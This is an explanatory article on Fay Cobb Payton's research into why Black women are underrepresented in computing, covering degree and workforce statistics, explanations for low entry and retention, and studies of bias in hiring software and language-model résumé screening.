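# Fay Cobb Payton on why Black women are underrepresented in computing

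## Who is Fay Cobb Payton, and what gap is she trying to explain?

Fay Cobb Payton is a US scholar of information systems, the study of how organizations use computers and data. She has written about health records, bias in software, and who gets to study and work in computing, a term she uses to cover computer science, information systems and information science. She argues that Black women are underrepresented in computing mainly because of how the field pictures, treats and rewards people, and that their absence makes biased technology more likely. She did much of this research with co-authors, and much of it describes all women or all Black people, so her figures are not always specific to Black women.

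### From engineering to information systems

Payton attended a magnet high school in Georgia for students who planned to become doctors, but she gave up that plan during clinical rotations because she could not stomach surgery. She found another direction during a summer internship at a national laboratory. She entered readings from sensors that measured employees' exposure to hazards, and her supervisor then told her to write code to compute basic statistics and look for outliers. This account comes from *Oral-History:Fay Cobb Payton*, a December 2020 interview by Roli Varma of the University of New Mexico, hosted by the Engineering and Technology History Wiki (ETHW). Payton's father, a semi-skilled worker who had not been to college, encouraged her toward engineering during a car ride home.

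Payton has a degree in industrial and systems engineering from Georgia Tech and degrees in accounting and business from Clark Atlanta University. After college she worked at IBM, where her training covered software design and hardware specification. For her doctorate in information and decision systems at Case Western Reserve University, she worked with financial and clinical data and helped design home-care systems for people with HIV and for people with Alzheimer's disease and their caregivers. A systems engineer on her doctoral committee asked her how far her findings would generalize. Payton traces her habit of asking what context a finding comes from, and later who is missing from the data, to that question. This habit connects her work on health technology with her work on inclusion.

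She was an associate professor at North Carolina State University when her book came out in 2014 and a full professor there by 2020. She also served a rotation at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computing research, where she started a program for minority-serving institutions.

Payton now works at Rutgers University–Newark. The most recent dated source, NJHCQI's *Take Five Interview with Fay Cobb Payton, PhD, MBA* (2025), which the New Jersey Health Care Quality Institute posted on October 22, describes her as executive director of the university's Institute for Data, Research and Innovation Science (IDRIS). The institute's own biography, IDRIS's *Fay Cobb Payton, Ph.D*, adds that she is a tenured professor of mathematics and computer science and professor emerita at NC State. An undated Brookings biography lists her as a visiting scholar at Rutgers–Newark.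 Another undated page, blackcomputeHER's *Fay Cobb Payton*, lists her as chief programs officer of the Kapor Center, an Oakland organization that works on racial equity in technology. That job is very probably a past one, since the 2025 interview places her at Rutgers–Newark and the IDRIS biography lists no Kapor Center role.

When Varma asked what university had been like for a woman of color, Payton answered, "Isolating." She saw no other Black women around her, and no Hispanic or Native American women. Once, as a doctoral student, she got into an elevator with several other Black people who were going to a different floor. When she pressed the button for the sixth floor, where her department was, a professor laughed and told her she had pressed the wrong one. Some of her peers thought she was the affirmative action candidate, and she heard it said aloud.

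In industry, Payton saw few Black women in leadership. She had mentors, who give advice, but no sponsor, a senior person who uses their influence to advance someone's career. She told Varma that academic life isolated her again, and her taste for working across departments did not help on the tenure track.

These are one person's memories, told years later to an interviewer who had asked about such incidents. They don't show how common the incidents are or whether they drive people out of the field, and Payton herself stayed. They do help explain where she looks for causes. She says she had parents who pushed mathematics, a teacher who put her in front of a computer and an early technical internship, yet she still met the elevator professor after she entered the field.

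### Intersectionality and the double bind

Payton's 2014 book, *Leveraging Intersectionality: Seeing and Not Seeing*, collects her research on science and engineering education and on experiences in universities and companies. The term "intersectionality" comes from Kimberlé Crenshaw, a law professor, and refers to her idea that race, gender and other identities combine to produce experiences that none of them explains alone. On this view, adding what happens to women to what happens to Black people doesn't fully describe a Black woman's working life.

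In NC State's *Intersectionality*, an interview about the book, Payton said she had borrowed the list of identity markers, which for her includes age and religion as well as race and gender. She also stressed that how others see people shapes their experience as much as how they see themselves. She said she borrowed the idea because people working on inclusion in science and engineering had made very little use of it. She hoped universities and companies would redesign their diversity plans around it.

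Her version is loose. Her example in the interview was a news story about Black men in universities, and she moved easily from race and gender to "diversity of thought." The research behind the book covered the experiences of African Americans, Native Americans, Hispanic people and women. So the book argues for looking at combinations of identities in general, and Black women are one case.

An older term, the "double bind," fits that case more closely. It describes the position of women of color in science, who face barriers of both race and gender, and it comes from a 1976 report, *The Double Bind: The Price of Being a Minority Woman in Science*. Payton took it up in *Countering the Negative Image of Women in Computing*, an article she wrote with a colleague in Finland for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. (The article places the 1976 study in the *Harvard Educational Review*, which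 actually ran a follow-up decades later.) Most of the article is about media images of women, but it also gives the degree figures Payton starts from. The numbers become very small at the doctoral level. The article cites 2008 data showing that minority women earned 2.1% of computer science doctorates, or 14 people.

The statistical case for looking at combinations needs only arithmetic. Take an invented college that graduates 1,000 computing students in each of two years.

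| Graduates | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 50 | 25 |
| Black men | 50 | 75 |
| Other women | 200 | 225 |
| Other men | 700 | 675 |
| **All women** | **250 (25%)** | **250 (25%)** |
| **All Black graduates** | **100 (10%)** | **100 (10%)** |

If the number of Black women graduating halves while the numbers of Black men and other women rise enough to offset the loss, the totals for women and for Black graduates stay flat. A dean who tracks only those two totals would conclude that nothing has changed.

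The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the NSF's statistical arm, reports that underrepresented minorities raised their share of science and engineering bachelor's degrees from 17.83% in 2008 to 24.05% in 2018. That figure combines Black, Hispanic and American Indian graduates of both sexes across all science and engineering fields, so it could rise even while Black women's share of degrees in a particular field was falling.

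### The fall from 5.10% to 2.61%

Black women earned 5.10% of US bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1995 and 2.61%, or roughly 1,460 degrees, in 2014, according to the NSF data that Payton and her co-author cite. They don't state the base for these percentages, but it is all computer science bachelor's degrees awarded in the country, to men and women, including foreign students. Women of all groups earned 18.1% of the degrees in 2014, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics table *Bachelor's degrees awarded to women, by field, citizenship, ethnicity, and race* lists 10,144 women that year, which implies a total of about 56,000 degrees. The 1,007 Latina graduates in the same table are 1.8% of that total, which agrees with the 1.79% in Payton's article.

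Black women were 6.6% of US residents aged 18 to 64 in 2014 (National Science Foundation, 2017). Their share of the degrees was about two-fifths as large.

About three-quarters of the fall in Black women's share of computer science bachelor's degrees matches the decline among women overall, and about a quarter is additional. Women's share fell from 28.5% in 1995 to 18.1% in 2014, a loss of a little over a third. If Black women's share had fallen at the same rate, it would have ended at about 3.2%. Instead, it fell by nearly half, to 2.61%. Latinas' share hardly changed over the same years (1.75% to 1.79%).

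The 2014 figures also suggest that the two barriers do not simply multiply. Black women were about 14% of the women who earned these degrees (2.61 divided by 18.1) and about 13% of women aged 18 to 64. The comparison is rough, since the graduates include foreign students and most were in their twenties, but it suggests that Black women's shortfall at the bachelor's level in 2014 was largely the shortfall of women in general. Payton's article also reports that men earned 70% of the computing degrees awarded to Black graduates in 2012. Black women therefore earned 30%, a higher share than women earned in computer science overall. These figures don't test her claims about what happens to Black women in departments and jobs, but they do make the degree share, taken alone, weak evidence of a barrier that only Black women face.

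### Newer figures, and what each one counts

US institutions more than doubled the number of bachelor's degrees they awarded in computer and information sciences between 2014 and 2024, according to the National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026). A group could therefore have earned twice as many of these degrees in 2024 as in 2014 without increasing its share.

In 2023, more than twice as many Black, Latina and Native American women earned computing degrees as in 2017, according to the National Girls Collaborative Project's *STEM Statistics*. The whole field took up to ten years to double its degrees, so these women's combined share probably rose. The figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from Black women, because it pools three groups, and Latinas' numbers were already climbing (from 551 computer science bachelor's degrees in 2008 to 1,219 in 2016).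 Women of all groups earned 23% of computer science degrees in 2023, according to the same organization. That share was higher than in 2014 but still lower than in 1995.

*Science and engineering bachelor's degrees earned by Black or African American women*, from the NSF's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, covers 2008 to 2018. Its percentages are based only on US citizens and permanent residents. Excluding foreign students makes every share slightly higher, so a difference between these shares and Payton's 2.61% is not in itself evidence of progress.

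A more recent figure covers engineering, a neighboring field. Black women earned 1.1% of the 183,251 US engineering degrees awarded in 2024, from bachelor's to doctorate, according to Women in Academia Report's *Women Earned One Quarter of All Engineering Degrees Awarded in 2024* (2026). That total includes computer science taught as an engineering discipline but leaves out the rest of computing, so the 1.1% figure does not update the 2.61% figure either.

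The workforce figures for Black women are even less clear. Payton's article reports that women were 25% of computing professionals, "with only 4% of them African American (3%) or Latina (1%)." Taken literally, this means Black women were 3% of the women, or less than 1% of all computing professionals. But the 3% may instead be their share of all computing professionals, which would be four times as large.

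Newer official data have a clearly defined base, but it covers all science and engineering occupations, not just computing. In 2023 Black workers held 727,879 of the 9.6 million US jobs in these occupations, or 7.5%, against 11.3% of all US jobs. Both percentages are calculated from counts in the National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026), which cover employed people aged 25 to 75. If Black workers had also held 11.3% of the science and engineering jobs, there would have been about 365,000 more Black scientists, engineers and computing workers. Like the dean's line about "Black graduates," the data don't separate women from men within each racial group.

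The closest thing to a combined figure is in the National Girls Collaborative Project's *The State of Girls in STEM* (2026). Latina, Black and Native American women together make up less than 10% of the US workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), while women overall make up 35%. But STEM is much broader than computing. The National Science Board's definition covers a quarter of all American workers, including millions in health care, a sector that employs many women. The figure of less than 10% can therefore include Black women who work as nurses as well as those who write software.

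## Why do few Black women enter computing, and why do some leave?

Payton's account of why few Black women enter computing begins with the media. In their 2019 article *Countering the Negative Image of Women in Computing*, she and Eleni Berki argue that news stories, films and pictures give people a mental model of who works in computing, and that this model influences which subjects, degrees and careers they choose. A girl who sees nobody like herself in the field is less likely to choose it.

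Payton and Berki's examples include a 2014 list of the 30 most influential living computer scientists. It included one woman, the British chip designer Sophie Wilson, in 30th place. Payton and Berki think that lists like this often work as "an unofficial recruitment policy." According to the article, popular stories about women programmers largely ignored Black women until the film *Hidden Figures* came out in 2016.

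Payton and Berki drew their own evidence from quotations in a 2015 Huffington Post article, a 2014 blog post from National Public Radio (NPR) and a set of 2014 interviews from the UK Women in Tech Council. They chose these sources because each reported on women in computing and reached a large audience. They sorted the quotations into themes and the themes into three categories: extraordinary achievement, intellectual differences, and the hypermasculine old boys' club.

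This method can show that an image exists, but not how common it is, because Payton and Berki did not sample media coverage or compare these stories with stories about men. Their choice of sources is also a little odd. The Huffington Post headline is a question about whether the stereotype that women can't be geniuses is causing gender gaps, and the NPR post is about forgotten female programmers. Both pieces appear to challenge the stereotype, and might well lead a reader to doubt it.

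The argument that media images influence whether women choose computing relies on other researchers' experiments. Sapna Cheryan and colleagues showed young women media portrayals of female computer scientists who didn't fit the usual stereotype (introverted, narrowly focused, "non-feminine"), and the women then expressed more interest in computing. In two experiments from 2012, Stefanie Simon and Crystal Hoyt found that women who had seen images of women in non-stereotypical roles thought less negatively of themselves and were more ambitious to lead. These experiments recorded what women said, not which degrees they later took, and they studied women in general. *Transforming Trajectories for Women of Color in Tech* (2022), a research review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls for more work on how computing stereotypes affect girls of color in particular.

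### "Better than exceptional"

Payton and Berki's best-known claim goes further than these experiments. They cite a 2010 study of 86 British scientists and conclude that ordinary men can take part fully in computing, while women have to be exceptional. They then infer that women of color have to be better than exceptional, and ask, "How can minority women be better than exceptional?" In her 2020 interview with ETHW, Payton said more bluntly that men can be mediocre, women have to be almost exceptional, and women of color have to be more than that.

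The best support for the claim comes from the National Academies review, which collects interviews with women of color who work in technology. In one study, women of color had to do more than white male coworkers to be seen as equally qualified. In another, an African American programmer said people often told her she wasn't technical enough, "which is funny because I write code for a living." Most of the studies in the review are small and qualitative. They are good evidence that some Black women feel they are held to a higher standard. To show that evaluators actually apply one, researchers would need a different design, such as giving evaluators identical work under different names.

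### Black faculty and the service tax

Payton's own research on leaving is about professors. In a 2018 paper, she, Lynette Yarger and Anthony Pinter examined why universities struggle to attract and keep Black faculty in computing. North Carolina State University's *Study Highlights Challenges Facing Black Computing Faculty* summarizes the paper. According to the survey they cite, Black professors were 1.3% of computing faculty in departments that grant PhDs.

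The researchers used text-mining software, which finds patterns in the words of many documents, to look for microaggressions in 135 news articles published since 2010 by outlets that cover higher education. Microaggressions are brief, commonplace slights, intended or not, that convey hostility or insensitivity. The researchers found five topics in the articles: jobs and race, gender and race, family, tenure, and dialogue. They concluded that microaggressions isolate Black faculty from their colleagues, much as they isolate Black students. They also found a "service tax," meaning that universities ask Black faculty to do more committee and diversity work than their peers, and this work counts less toward promotion than the work it displaces.

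A service tax could keep itself going. Suppose a college wants a Black professor on each of 12 committees. With 12 Black professors, each would serve on one committee, but with only three, each serves on four and has less time for the research needed for promotion. Some of them then leave, and the rest have to serve on even more committees.

The study analyzed 135 articles about Black faculty and didn't survey Black women or faculty of any kind. Journalists and columnists are more likely to write about a professor's mistreatment than about an uneventful career, so the articles can't show how many professors face the service tax or how many hours it takes. The link between isolation and leaving is also tentative. Payton said that isolation "likely contributes" to departures, which matched what she and her co-authors had seen anecdotally.

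Departments also had few new Black women to hire, however well they treated their Black faculty. Yamaguchi and Burge's *Intersectionality in the narratives of black women in computing* (2019) cites a survey of 268 PhD-granting institutions in which only four Black women completed computing doctorates in a year.

### Why people leave tech jobs

For industry, Payton and Berki rely on a survey by the polling firm Harris Poll and the Kapor Center, where Payton has since worked. *Tech Leavers Study* (Scott, Kapor Klein and Onovakpuri, 2017) surveyed 2,006 US adults who had voluntarily left a technology job in the previous three years. Unfair treatment was the most common major reason for leaving, cited by 37%. Payton and Berki quote the report's conclusion that unfairness "most acutely affects" underrepresented professionals.

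The survey's own figures fit that conclusion only in part. "Underrepresented" here means Black, Latino and Native American.

| Group | Left over unfairness | Experienced stereotyping | Passed over for promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented women | 36% | 24% | 30% |
| White and Asian women | 28% | 12% | 22% |
| Underrepresented men | 40% | 23% | 20% |
| White and Asian men | 38% | 14% | 22% |

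Underrepresented women were slightly less likely than white and Asian men to say they had left over unfairness. By race alone, 34% of Black respondents, 35% of white respondents and 44% of Asian respondents gave this reason. The groups differed more in the kind of treatment they described. Underrepresented women were about twice as likely as white and Asian women to report stereotyping, and were the most likely of any group to say an employer had passed them over for promotion. Among underrepresented men and women, stereotyping was the strongest predictor of leaving over unfairness. This supports a narrower version of Payton's claim, that race and gender affect how employers mistreat people, even if people in most groups leave over unfairness at similar rates.

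In the survey, 11% of underrepresented women reported unwanted sexual attention, compared with 10% of white and Asian women and 12% of underrepresented men. Later accounts sometimes overstate these findings. For example, the National Academies review cites the survey as showing that women of color were much more likely than their peers to experience sexual harassment.

Scott and colleagues don't report Black women separately. Black people made up 7% of the sample, or about 140 respondents, so if the usual gender split held, only about 50 were Black women. Everyone surveyed had left a job, so the survey can't show whether Black women leave more often than anyone else. The leavers also include people who moved from one software company to another. Respondents cited unfairness only slightly more often than the next reason, looking for a better opportunity (35%). When asked what would have kept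 them in their jobs, 73% said more pay and 57% said a fairer culture.

The report's widely quoted estimate that unfairness costs $16 billion a year depends on several assumptions. Scott and colleagues took 4.98 million computing workers, assumed that 6.15% quit each year, and applied the survey's unfairness rates to get about 112,000 departures due to unfairness. They priced each departure at one and a half times an average salary, or about $145,000. The quit rate is the average of two figures, 3.2% and 9.1%. Using only the lower figure would give a total of about $8 billion, and using only the higher one would give about $24 billion. If a departure cost only the $17,000 that the report gives for hiring an engineer, the total would be $1.9 billion. The estimate covers workers of every race, so it provides little information about Black women.

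### Is the main loss at entry or exit?

The pipeline explanation is that too few Black women pass through the earlier stages of schooling and training. The climate explanation is that departments and workplaces keep Black women out of computing by how they treat people day to day, including who gets heard, helped and promoted. One rough way to compare the explanations is to set Black women's share of degrees beside their share of jobs. Black women earned 2.61% of computer science bachelor's degrees in 2014. Payton and Berki's figure of 3% for the workforce was ambiguous, but Fisk, Watts and colleagues, in *Retaining Black Women in Computing* (2024), give 3% as Black women's share of all computing professionals.

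Black women's share of computing jobs isn't well below their share of computing degrees. It should be if they left those jobs much faster than other people. If both numbers are right, most of the shortfall exists by graduation, which supports the pipeline explanation.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Equal shares don't mean that few Black women leave, because their share would stay the same if half of every group left. The workforce also includes people who graduated years ago, when Black women earned a larger share of degrees (5.10% in 1995). If that share had fallen steadily to 2.61%, and every graduating class had been the same size, Black women would have been about 3.9% of all graduates over the period. Their 3% share of jobs is lower than that, which suggests that the field lost some of them after graduation. But many computing workers never took a computer science degree, and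 Black women who entered by other routes could mask the departure of those who did. A headcount also doesn't show whether Black women hold senior or junior jobs.

Figures for women as a whole suggest that both entry and exit contribute to underrepresentation, but that entry contributes more. Women leave computing jobs in the United States at a rate 45% higher than men, according to *Countering the Negative Image of Women in Computing*. Women also used to leave computer science degrees faster than men. Joanne Cohoon found in her 2000 dissertation that 21% of women and 15% of men left these programs each year, as reported in *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025). At those rates, a class that was 20% female would be about 17% female after three years. Before college, women's share of the students planning to major in computer science fell much more, from 37% in 1991 to 20%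 in 2001.

Black students' interest fell too. Yamaguchi and Burge report that the figure for Black first-year students planning to major in mathematics or computer science fell from about 17% in 1998 to 9% in 2014. They describe these figures, which combine men and women, as percentages of Black students. The figures are more likely Black students' share of everyone planning such a major, since by their own numbers only about 5% of all first-year students planned one. If so, Black students' share of intending majors fell by nearly half among students who had not yet attended a college class.

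### The case for early preparation

The strongest evidence for the pipeline explanation comes from schools. Students of color are less likely to attend a school that offers computer science, especially college-level Advanced Placement (AP) courses. Girls of color are about 21% of US school students but only 7% of those taking AP computer science, according to the National Academies. In 2019, 3,477 Black girls took one of these courses. Students who take the more advanced AP exam are seven to eight times as likely as others to major in computer science. Some of that difference must reflect existing interest, since students who like programming tend to choose the course, but students can't choose it if their school doesn't offer it. There is also evidence that exposure can create interest. Girls of color in one summer program became significantly more interested in computer science after taking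 several courses.

School funding and course lists can't fully explain why so few Black women enter computing. Black girls and Black boys mostly attend the same schools, yet in 2012 most Black computing graduates were men. The images that Payton and Berki describe are one possible explanation for this difference. A racially mixed department doesn't necessarily close the gender gap. Hernandez, Piam and colleagues (2025) report that over half of computer science majors at the University of Massachusetts Boston are students of color, but men still outnumber women by five to one.

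Payton accepts that early exposure matters. In the ETHW interview she said that young people need to see others like themselves in computing from an early age, and that they need support beyond learning to code. But she objects to stopping there. "Resilience is not enough," she said, when Black women still have to work in environments that are often toxic. She also thinks a field's climate affects who enters it, because people choose a field partly by what they have seen and heard of it. A student whose older cousin says she was miserable and the only Black woman in her computing program may choose another major, and retention figures would not count her.

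This reply is plausible, and it shifts the dispute to why Black women are underrepresented in computing. Pipeline figures show only when they drop out of the count. A low rate of entry is compatible with Payton's account but doesn't confirm it, since poor schools, family advice or a preference for other work could just as well explain the low rate. Rankin, Thomas and Erete give her some support by noting that Black women's share of computing dropped despite a range of school and college programs meant to raise it. But the programs may have been too small to matter, or the share might have fallen further without them.

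Historically Black colleges make up about 3% of US colleges but produce 25% of Black science and engineering bachelor's graduates, according to the National Academies. Women who studied computing at them describe encouraging teachers and a sense of security. These findings also fit the climate explanation, but students who choose these colleges may differ from other Black students in ways that also affect their choice of major.

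### Studies that report Black women separately

Most surveys include too few Black women to analyze separately. To get a larger sample, Fisk and colleagues pooled responses from 2008 to 2017 from undergraduates in STARS, a national program meant to broaden participation in computing. (Coauthor Jamie Payton of Temple University is not Fay Cobb Payton.) Their sample of 814 students included 142 Black women. Students rated how much the program had helped them in 12 ways, such as building confidence or skills, and how much it had strengthened their intention to stay in computing.

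For Black women, two of the 12 had a statistically significant link with intending to stay: learning about careers and working more closely with faculty. A one-point rise in career awareness, on a six-point scale, went with a 0.22-point rise in intention to stay. The rise for greater confidence was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.34 for white men. Fisk and colleagues suggest that Black women must already be highly confident and committed to choose computing in college. If so, the less certain students were gone before the survey began, which would be a version of Payton's "better than exceptional."

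The study is limited because only 37% of participants responded, and all of them had chosen to join the program. They rated the program's benefits and their own plans in the same questionnaire, so a student who liked STARS would probably score it high on both. The researchers also measured intentions, not whether anyone graduated. Still, the result on faculty fits Payton's view that how a department treats its students matters. The result on careers fits the pipeline explanation at least as well, since schools can provide information about jobs.

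Yamaguchi and Burge interviewed 93 Black women who had stayed in computing, most of them professors or research scientists. The women wanted support to begin in middle school and continue through leadership training at work. The interviews did not include women who had left, whose views may differ.

Newer research more often reports results for Black women separately, but it rarely follows them over time. Dekhane and Napier (2026), in *An Intersectional Approach to Exploring Computing Academic Success Self-Efficacy*, found that different factors predict Black women's and Black men's confidence that they can succeed in computing courses. The factors they tested included a sense of belonging, departmental support and earlier computing experience. *The Role of Social Identity in Shaping Biases Against Minorities* (2026) cites research by Twine, who documented how racism and sexism combine for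 Black and Latina women in Silicon Valley companies. Neither study measures the rate at which Black women leave computing or compares it with the rates for Black men and white women.

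## How does Payton connect who builds technology with biased technology?

Payton describes a loop in which a workforce with few women, Black people or Latinos builds hiring software. The software learns from past hiring what a good candidate looks like, and its selections then keep the workforce much as it was. Yarger, Payton and Neupane make this argument in *Algorithmic Equity in the Hiring of Underrepresented IT Job Candidates* (2020), a conceptual paper that draws on other people's research and presents no new data. The paper discusses women, African Americans and Latinos in information technology, but seldom Black women as a separate group.

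The loop depends on two claims. One is that hiring software shuts out groups that are already underrepresented. The other is that a more diverse team would build fairer software, because people tend to overlook problems they don't have. Yarger and colleagues support the second claim with a quote from an interview with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru: "When problems don't affect us, we don't think they're that important." They also say that turnover from unfair treatment keeps the workforce homogeneous.

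### How past hiring gets into the software

Their main example is a recruiting tool that Amazon built to rate applicants for software jobs and other technical posts. The tool looked for patterns in résumés the company had already received. Most came from men, and the tool learned to rate women lower. This is algorithmic bias, or systematic unfairness to a group in a computer system's results, whether or not its designers intended it. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had scrapped the tool.

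The Amazon case is good evidence that old data can produce new bias, but weak evidence that it matters who builds the technology, since training on men's résumés could bias a model no matter who built it. Amazon also dropped the tool, so the case doesn't show the whole loop, and the reported bias was against women in general rather than Black women specifically.

For evidence on race, Yarger and colleagues rely on Lincoln Quillian and others' review of 28 field experiments. In these experiments, researchers applied for real jobs as matched, fictional candidates of different races. White applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap for Black applicants had not narrowed since 1989.

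Suppose 100 Black and 900 white people with equal qualifications apply for a job, and recruiters call back 10% of the Black applicants. With the 36% gap, they would call back 13.6% of the white applicants, or about 122 people. Black applicants would then make up 10% of the pool but only 7.6% of the callbacks. A model trained to imitate these recruiters would reproduce the same bias, as long as something in the résumé, such as a name or an address, correlated with race.

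The same experiments are also an argument for screening software, because companies that give it up go back to human recruiters, who produced the 36% gap.

### Design justice and five kinds of bias

Yarger and colleagues want designers to break the loop by using design justice, Sasha Costanza-Chock's framework, which asks who designs a system, who benefits from it and who is harmed. They list seven questions. For a program that screens résumés, the questions might run as follows:

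- Who gets to design it?
- Do they design it for job seekers, or with them?
- Which values does it build in? (Does "good fit" mean "like our present staff"?)
- How do the designers frame the problem? (They might want to save recruiters time, or to find people whom recruiters overlook.)
- Where does the design work happen, and who can't get into the room?
- Who owns the program, profits from it and answers for its mistakes?
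- What stories do people tell about how it came to be?

The questions could help a team notice a choice it made without thinking. They don't provide a rule for what to do when two answers conflict, such as when job seekers want to know how the program scores them and the owner wants to keep that secret.

Yarger and colleagues use five categories from Microsoft researchers to identify where bias comes from. Most of the original examples (such as photo filters that impose a European idea of beauty) aren't about hiring, so the table below uses hiring examples. The examples for automation and interaction bias are invented.

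| Kind of bias | What goes wrong | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The training data leave out part of the population | A model learns from résumés that came mostly from men |
| Association | The data contain a cultural bias, and the model repeats it | Past recruiters favored white men, so the model treats traits common among white men as signs of quality |
| Automation | An automatic decision overrides social context | A program rejects everyone with a gap in employment, including people who were caring for a parent |
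| Interaction | Users teach the system their own biases | Recruiters skip Black women's profiles, and a site that learns from clicks stops showing them |
| Confirmation | Crude personalization makes assumptions about a person or group | A site shows advertisements for executive jobs only to men |

The five categories overlap. Yarger and colleagues discuss Amazon's tool under association and confirmation bias, but it fits dataset bias just as well. A diverse team with the same résumés and deadline could make any of these mistakes, so the list explains how software becomes biased better than it supports the claim about who builds it.

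### The tools they praise

Yarger and colleagues praise four companies for trying to design bias out from the start. Blendoor removes names, photos and dates from candidates' profiles. GapJumpers has applicants take anonymous skills tests and ranks them by their results. Interviewing.io gives students anonymous practice interviews and introduces the best performers to employers, and reported that 38% of its university candidates came from groups underrepresented in technology. Textio scores the wording of job advertisements and suggests replacing "rock star," which attracts more men, with "high performer."

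They then admit that "we do not yet have empirical evidence" on whether such software helps or hinders efforts to diversify technology. Interviewing.io's 38% measures who used the service, not who got a job. Hiding names also leaves other clues in place. The paper notes that an address or the name of a college can stand in for race.

They also said that researchers knew little about how job seekers see these systems. Yarger and Antonio Girona later took up that question in *To Impress an Algorithm* (2024). In focus groups, 47 computing students at a US university, nearly half of them Black and most of them women, discussed hiring software. Most thought that a program and a person were about equally fair at screening résumés. But applicants can't see how a system treats everyone else, so their opinions can't settle whether it is fair.

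### A health website designed with Black women

Payton had already tried to build technology with the people it was meant for. In *Online HIV prevention information* (2014), Payton, Lynette Kvasny (who later published as Lynette Yarger) and Kiwanuka-Tondo suggested that giving Black women ownership of online health information might make it more effective against HIV. Payton's team built a website, myHealthImpactNetwork, to test this idea among Black women in college.

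The team first asked students what was wrong with existing HIV websites. The students wanted less clinical language, pictures of "those who look like me," charts in place of long text, and a presence on social media. Three students joined the design team. Payton told Broadly, a women's site run by Vice, that the women the HIV site was for responded to the finished version by saying, "Wow, you actually listened to us."

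Most of the students still didn't want anyone to see them using it. Payton and Kvasny's *Online HIV Awareness and Technology Affordance Benefits for Black Female Collegians* (2016) reports that none of the participants at the northern university followed the project on Twitter, although most had active accounts. One said that if she did, "people would automatically think that I'm positive." Many preferred pamphlets or a talk with a health professional, which leave no trace online. "We thought it would resonate and be accepted, and we were wrong," Payton said in NC State's *Study Finds Online HIV Prevention Resources Face Resistance From Black Female College Students*.

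The study was small, with 11 focus groups and 60 women according to the abstract, but six groups and 40 women according to the methods section. Payton and Kvasny also didn't compare their site with one designed by outsiders, so they can't say whether a conventional HIV site would have done worse. Still, the result complicates a simple version of Payton's argument, because the team misjudged how its audience would behave even though a Black woman led the project and students helped design it. Payton and Kvasny concluded that they had treated Black college women too much as a single group. They widened the site to cover topics such as mental health and fitness, and to include Black men.

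The focus groups, however, did find the problem, which was that women feared what their friends would think. Traffic figures could have shown that few women followed the account, but not that they had this fear. The focus group findings are close to what Payton means by "small data." In her 2020 interview with ETHW, she said that small or unstructured collections of data should be used with big data and "inclusive talent" to deal with bias. She added that fairness in AI is "not just a data problem," because someone decides which questions to ask, who does the designing and who is excluded.

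### Do hiring systems disadvantage Black women?

Recent tests of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly don't find the bias that Yarger and colleagues feared. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name, and asked whether to offer a phone interview for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, recommended interviews for candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names. It also favored men by 1.92 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white or male candidates. Nine favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and most favored women.

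Gao and colleagues report race and gender separately, so their results don't show how the models treat Black women in particular. Other studies have looked at race and gender together. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a large experiment from 2025 in which several models gave higher scores to women's names and lower scores to Black men's names. In their own test of four models, Roy and colleagues found little or no bias by name.

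*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of chatbots that screen résumés, reports mixed results for Black women and Black men across models and jobs. For a human resources job, one version of Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, gave significantly lower scores to both, and the penalty was larger for Black men. One version of Google's Gemini penalized only Black men for that job, and one version of Grok penalized neither. An audit that makes dozens of comparisons will find a few significant gaps by chance, so a single result of this kind deserves little weight.

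All these experiments change little besides the name, so they isolate discrimination by name. They can't detect a system that marks people down for things that differ between groups in real life, such as which college they attended. Studies of real applicants can detect this, and the largest one is much more favorable to Payton's argument.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of 4 million applications to 156 employers from Pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. For each job, Pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people who already worked in that role, then used it to find applicants who played like them. Yarger and colleagues describe almost exactly this mechanism. The model received no names, and Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. It had also released a bias-checking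 tool, which Yarger and colleagues mention.

US regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to decide when a gap in hiring deserves scrutiny. A hiring step has an adverse impact if it selects a group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Across all jobs, Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But a program that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could also pass if only its totals were tested. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, about 11% of the jobs had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those jobs received 26% of all applications from Black people.

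Of the 48 computer and mathematical jobs with enough Black applicants to test, 15 (31%) had an adverse impact on them, compared with 18% of jobs in all occupations. After a correction for false alarms, which the 11% figure already includes, the share for computing was 17%. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that the results surprised her because she had expected Pymetrics to be an example of best practice.

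The study doesn't separate Black women from Black men, and 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The records end in 2022, before employers could use today's language models. The researchers also didn't test whether the games predict job performance, so the study shows unequal results but not how much of the inequality an employer could justify. A court may soon consider similar questions, because in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, must face claims that its screening discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

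Fairer screening may also change the workforce less than expected, because people make the later decisions. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, used records of 799,000 applicants to eight technology companies to simulate a rule that every shortlist must contain as many women as men. In jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they averaged 31% of the pool. The rule raised their share of the shortlist to 50%, but their share of those who got past the first interview rose only to 41%. In engineering and technical jobs, it rose from 23% to 36%.

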